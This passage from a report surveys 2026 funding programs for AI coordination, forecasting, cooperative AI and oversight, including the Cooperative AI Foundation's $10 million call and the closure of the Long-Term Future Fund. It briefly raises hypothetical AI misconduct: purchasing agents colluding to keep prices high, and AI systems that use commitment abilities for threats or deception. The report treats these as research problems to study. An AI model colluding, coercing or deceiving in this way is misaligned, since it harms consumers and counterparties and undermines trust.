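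The founder still thinks the area is promising, so the decision is weak evidence that the area has failed. It does show how short-lived funding affects small teams. The institute has enough money to maintain its software for at least four years but no longer has full-time staff to improve it.

### Ten million dollars for interacting agents

On June 11, 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British agency ARIA announced a fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists four research areas: building realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces; studying how large networks of agents behave; testing the systems that give agents identities and let them make commitments; and monitoring groups of agents after release.

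Almost all of this work concerns safe interaction among machines. For example, a researcher might study whether AI purchasing agents from rival companies learn to keep prices high together without being told to. That is a coordination problem in the broad sense, but solving it would not help the companies' directors agree to develop AI more slowly.

The third area comes closest to helping people cooperate. If Highland and Delta each used an AI agent to run their water agreement, each country would need to know that the other's agent represented its government and could not quietly withdraw a promise. A grant could fund tests of whether a commitment system survives attempts to cheat it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes lobbying and research that aims to advocate particular policies, so a grant could not pay for a campaign to get Highland's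 president to sign.

Applicants also had to show that businesses were unlikely to solve the problem. The same concern, that a grant might fund work that would happen anyway, counts against spending charitable money on ordinary negotiation software. Each grant can be up to $1 million, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the fall.

The foundation's own grants have a somewhat wider scope. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* describes its focus as "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI". An AI mediator between two governments could qualify, because it would involve several people and at least one AI system, but ordinary diplomacy between AI companies about how to build AI would not. The foundation's examples of possible projects include tools that help huge populations reach consensus and research on preventing severe conflicts that involve AI. Its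 highest priorities in that round, however, were understanding and measuring how well AI systems cooperate and how inclined they are to cooperate. Its grants up to then had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

### Favoring cooperation over coercion

An AI system that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, and one that understands what another party wants can also deceive that party. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, therefore wants to support research that does more to advance abilities that improve welfare in a wide range of situations than to advance those that are equally useful for deception or coercion. It calls this rule *differential progress*.

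Suppose one project would add 10 units to an AI system's ability to reach good agreements and 8 to its ability to make effective threats, while another would add 6 and 1. The rule favors the second project, though a funder that cared only about good agreements would choose the first. By the same reasoning, the foundation should prefer a commitment system that requires both sides' consent over one that lets either side bind itself alone.

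Nobody has such scores. The foundation has given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring coercive abilities, including those that also make honest commitments more credible. Until these exist, the rule depends on reviewers' guesses about how people will use a tool. It is still useful because it makes applicants consider threats as well as deals. The rule does not compare either kind of project with work on leaders' judgment, which is outside the foundation's mission.

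### Programs that pay for both

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation supported work on both judgment and coordination through a single program, the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship offered researchers and software builders $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on AI tools for either purpose, with office space in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from specialists. At the end, fellows could present prototypes to possible funders, including the foundation itself. The foundation worried that leaders would misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate even if they understood it, and it did not rank the two dangers.

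Several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter. That is a reasonable result for a 12-week program, since many prototypes are never developed further. But it is weak evidence of uptake, because a project can win a second grant before any government uses it. The foundation was considering more fellowships but had not decided.

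Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, also funds both kinds of work. In 2026 it invited proposals for AI tools that help groups deliberate, decide and cooperate, for ways AI agents can monitor one another, and for research on when human control improves decisions. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* typically offers $30,000 to $100,000 per project. Applications closed on October 31, and review takes about three months, so awards are likely in early 2027.

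One of the ideas it wants to support comes from Andrew Critch, who had argued that aligned AI would not solve coordination by itself. He proposes that agents cooperate by agreeing on boundaries to respect, which is easier than combining everyone's preferences into a single goal. Two rival companies might never agree on what AI is for, but they could agree to keep their agents out of each other's computers. Each company could then fall back on that agreement if wider talks failed.

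fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, put the annual budget of Foresight's wider program at about $3 million. That money also supports brain technology, longevity research and molecular engineering, so the part that goes to coordination must be smaller.

### Deliberation and oversight

Foresight also wants to fund insurance against harm from AI, which could work as an institutional check. Suppose an insurer thinks an AI company has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of damage in a year. The expected loss is $10 million, and the premium has to be at least that high. If outside inspections would halve the risk, the insurer can offer a company that accepts them a $5 million discount. The company then has a reason to let inspectors in, even if its directors think the danger is exaggerated. This does not work for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for them. Foresight acknowledges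 this limit and invites proposals to deal with it, such as mutual funds that AI companies pay into together.

Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, has pledged a much larger sum, $500 million over five years, for public-interest work on AI in general. Griffin (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, reports that its first awards, in May, included $3 million for the research organization Data & Society to lead an initiative on AI and civics with the Digital Public Library of America. The group set aside another $10 million for an open call expected in the summer. Civics work may help citizens understand AI policy, but it is different from a citizens' assembly whose recommendations a government has promised to answer. Of the programs described here, only Foresight's call and the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants specifically mention tools for collective deliberation, and neither has a separate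 budget for them.

Oversight has gained more from the growth in AI safety funding since the summer. Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in the fall to find founders for new AI safety institutions. It compares what AI needs to the accident investigators who examine plane crashes and the auditors who check companies' accounts. It offers a reward for referring successful founders because it thinks talented people are now scarcer than money.

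### A fund that closed for other reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund also closed in the second half of 2026, and its managers explained why. It had made over 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Many went to individuals and very new projects. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute also received funding.

In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing lead manager wrote that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do with their time. Some of the unusual grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, also created legal difficulties for the fund's host charity. He did not say that small AI projects had become less worthwhile. Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go to projects the old managers help choose, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding round expected to distribute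 $15–25 million from several donors. The rest will help start a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which may support forecasting, among other fields.

Two funds closed in 2026. Most of the work supported by one has moved elsewhere, and a forecasting project that lost one source of money can apply to another, so the closure does not necessarily mean the work failed. Coefficient Giving's closure might have had similar causes, but no reason was given, so it is impossible to tell.

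### Why the totals are weak evidence

The main programs differ in what they cover and how far they have got:

| Funder | Amount | What it mainly pays for | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning call | $8–10 million planned | Judgment | Closed, with fewer awards expected than planned |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Up to $10 million | Safe interaction among AI agents | Decisions due in fall 2026 |
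| Future of Life Foundation | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | Judgment and coordination tools | Finished, with several projects continuing |
| Foresight Institute | About $3 million a year for its whole program | Coordination, oversight and unrelated science | Applications under review |
| Humanity AI, as reported by Griffin | $500 million over five years | Public-interest work on AI | First awards in May 2026 |

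The figures for the two calls at the top are almost equal, but neither is the amount that researchers have received, because one funder reduced its plans and the other set only a maximum.

The comparison also depends on what counts as work on judgment. In the fall, Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and publishes the results. Finnveden thinks leaders lack accurate facts about the speed of that progress. The grant comes to about $23 million a year, while the entire Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, by one outside count. If the grant counts as work on judgment, Coefficient Giving may be spending more on leaders' understanding of AI than it did before it closed the fund. If it counts as general research, spending on judgment seems to have fallen.

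Some tools are just as hard to classify. The forecasting call invited software that reads an argument between two people and suggests bets they could make on it. If Highland and Delta disagreed about next year's rainfall, the same suggestions could improve both governments' judgment about how much rain to expect and help them coordinate on writing a payment rule that depends on it.

Spending also depends on who applies. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. The examples included technology for verifying international AI treaties and better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis. Suppose a funder receives 20 good proposals on forecasting at $500,000 each and two on verification at $1 million each, and funds them all.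 It would spend $10 million on forecasting and $2 million on verification even if it considered verification far more important.

The projects funders want but get no applications for may therefore be more informative than the grants they have made. The May post on grantmakers also listed verification technology and specialized auditors among dozens of projects that somebody should start. This is fairly good evidence that Coefficient Giving wants more work on verifying agreements than it can find. It is weaker evidence that Coefficient Giving prefers this work to forecasting, because a list of gaps leaves out fields that already have plenty of applicants.

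Even a good project with a willing funder can go without money. A reader of the May post named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving's money would sit unspent for lack of staff. The answer was that some organizations want to depend less on one donor, some could use more money but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others are still waiting for someone to have time to review them. Outsiders can't tell whether an unfunded project has been rejected or is still waiting for review.

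Large totals would be hard to interpret even if funders had enough staff and applicants. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to divide its money so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another, moving money when it doesn't. If it succeeded completely, the next dollar would do as much good in a $10 million program as in a $100 million one. In a letter, the chief executive says the organization now wants to focus less on such comparisons and more on solving whole problems, which often means finding a founder before there is anything to fund. Donors would find it more useful to know the best proposal each program turned down, and why, but funders seldom publish that.
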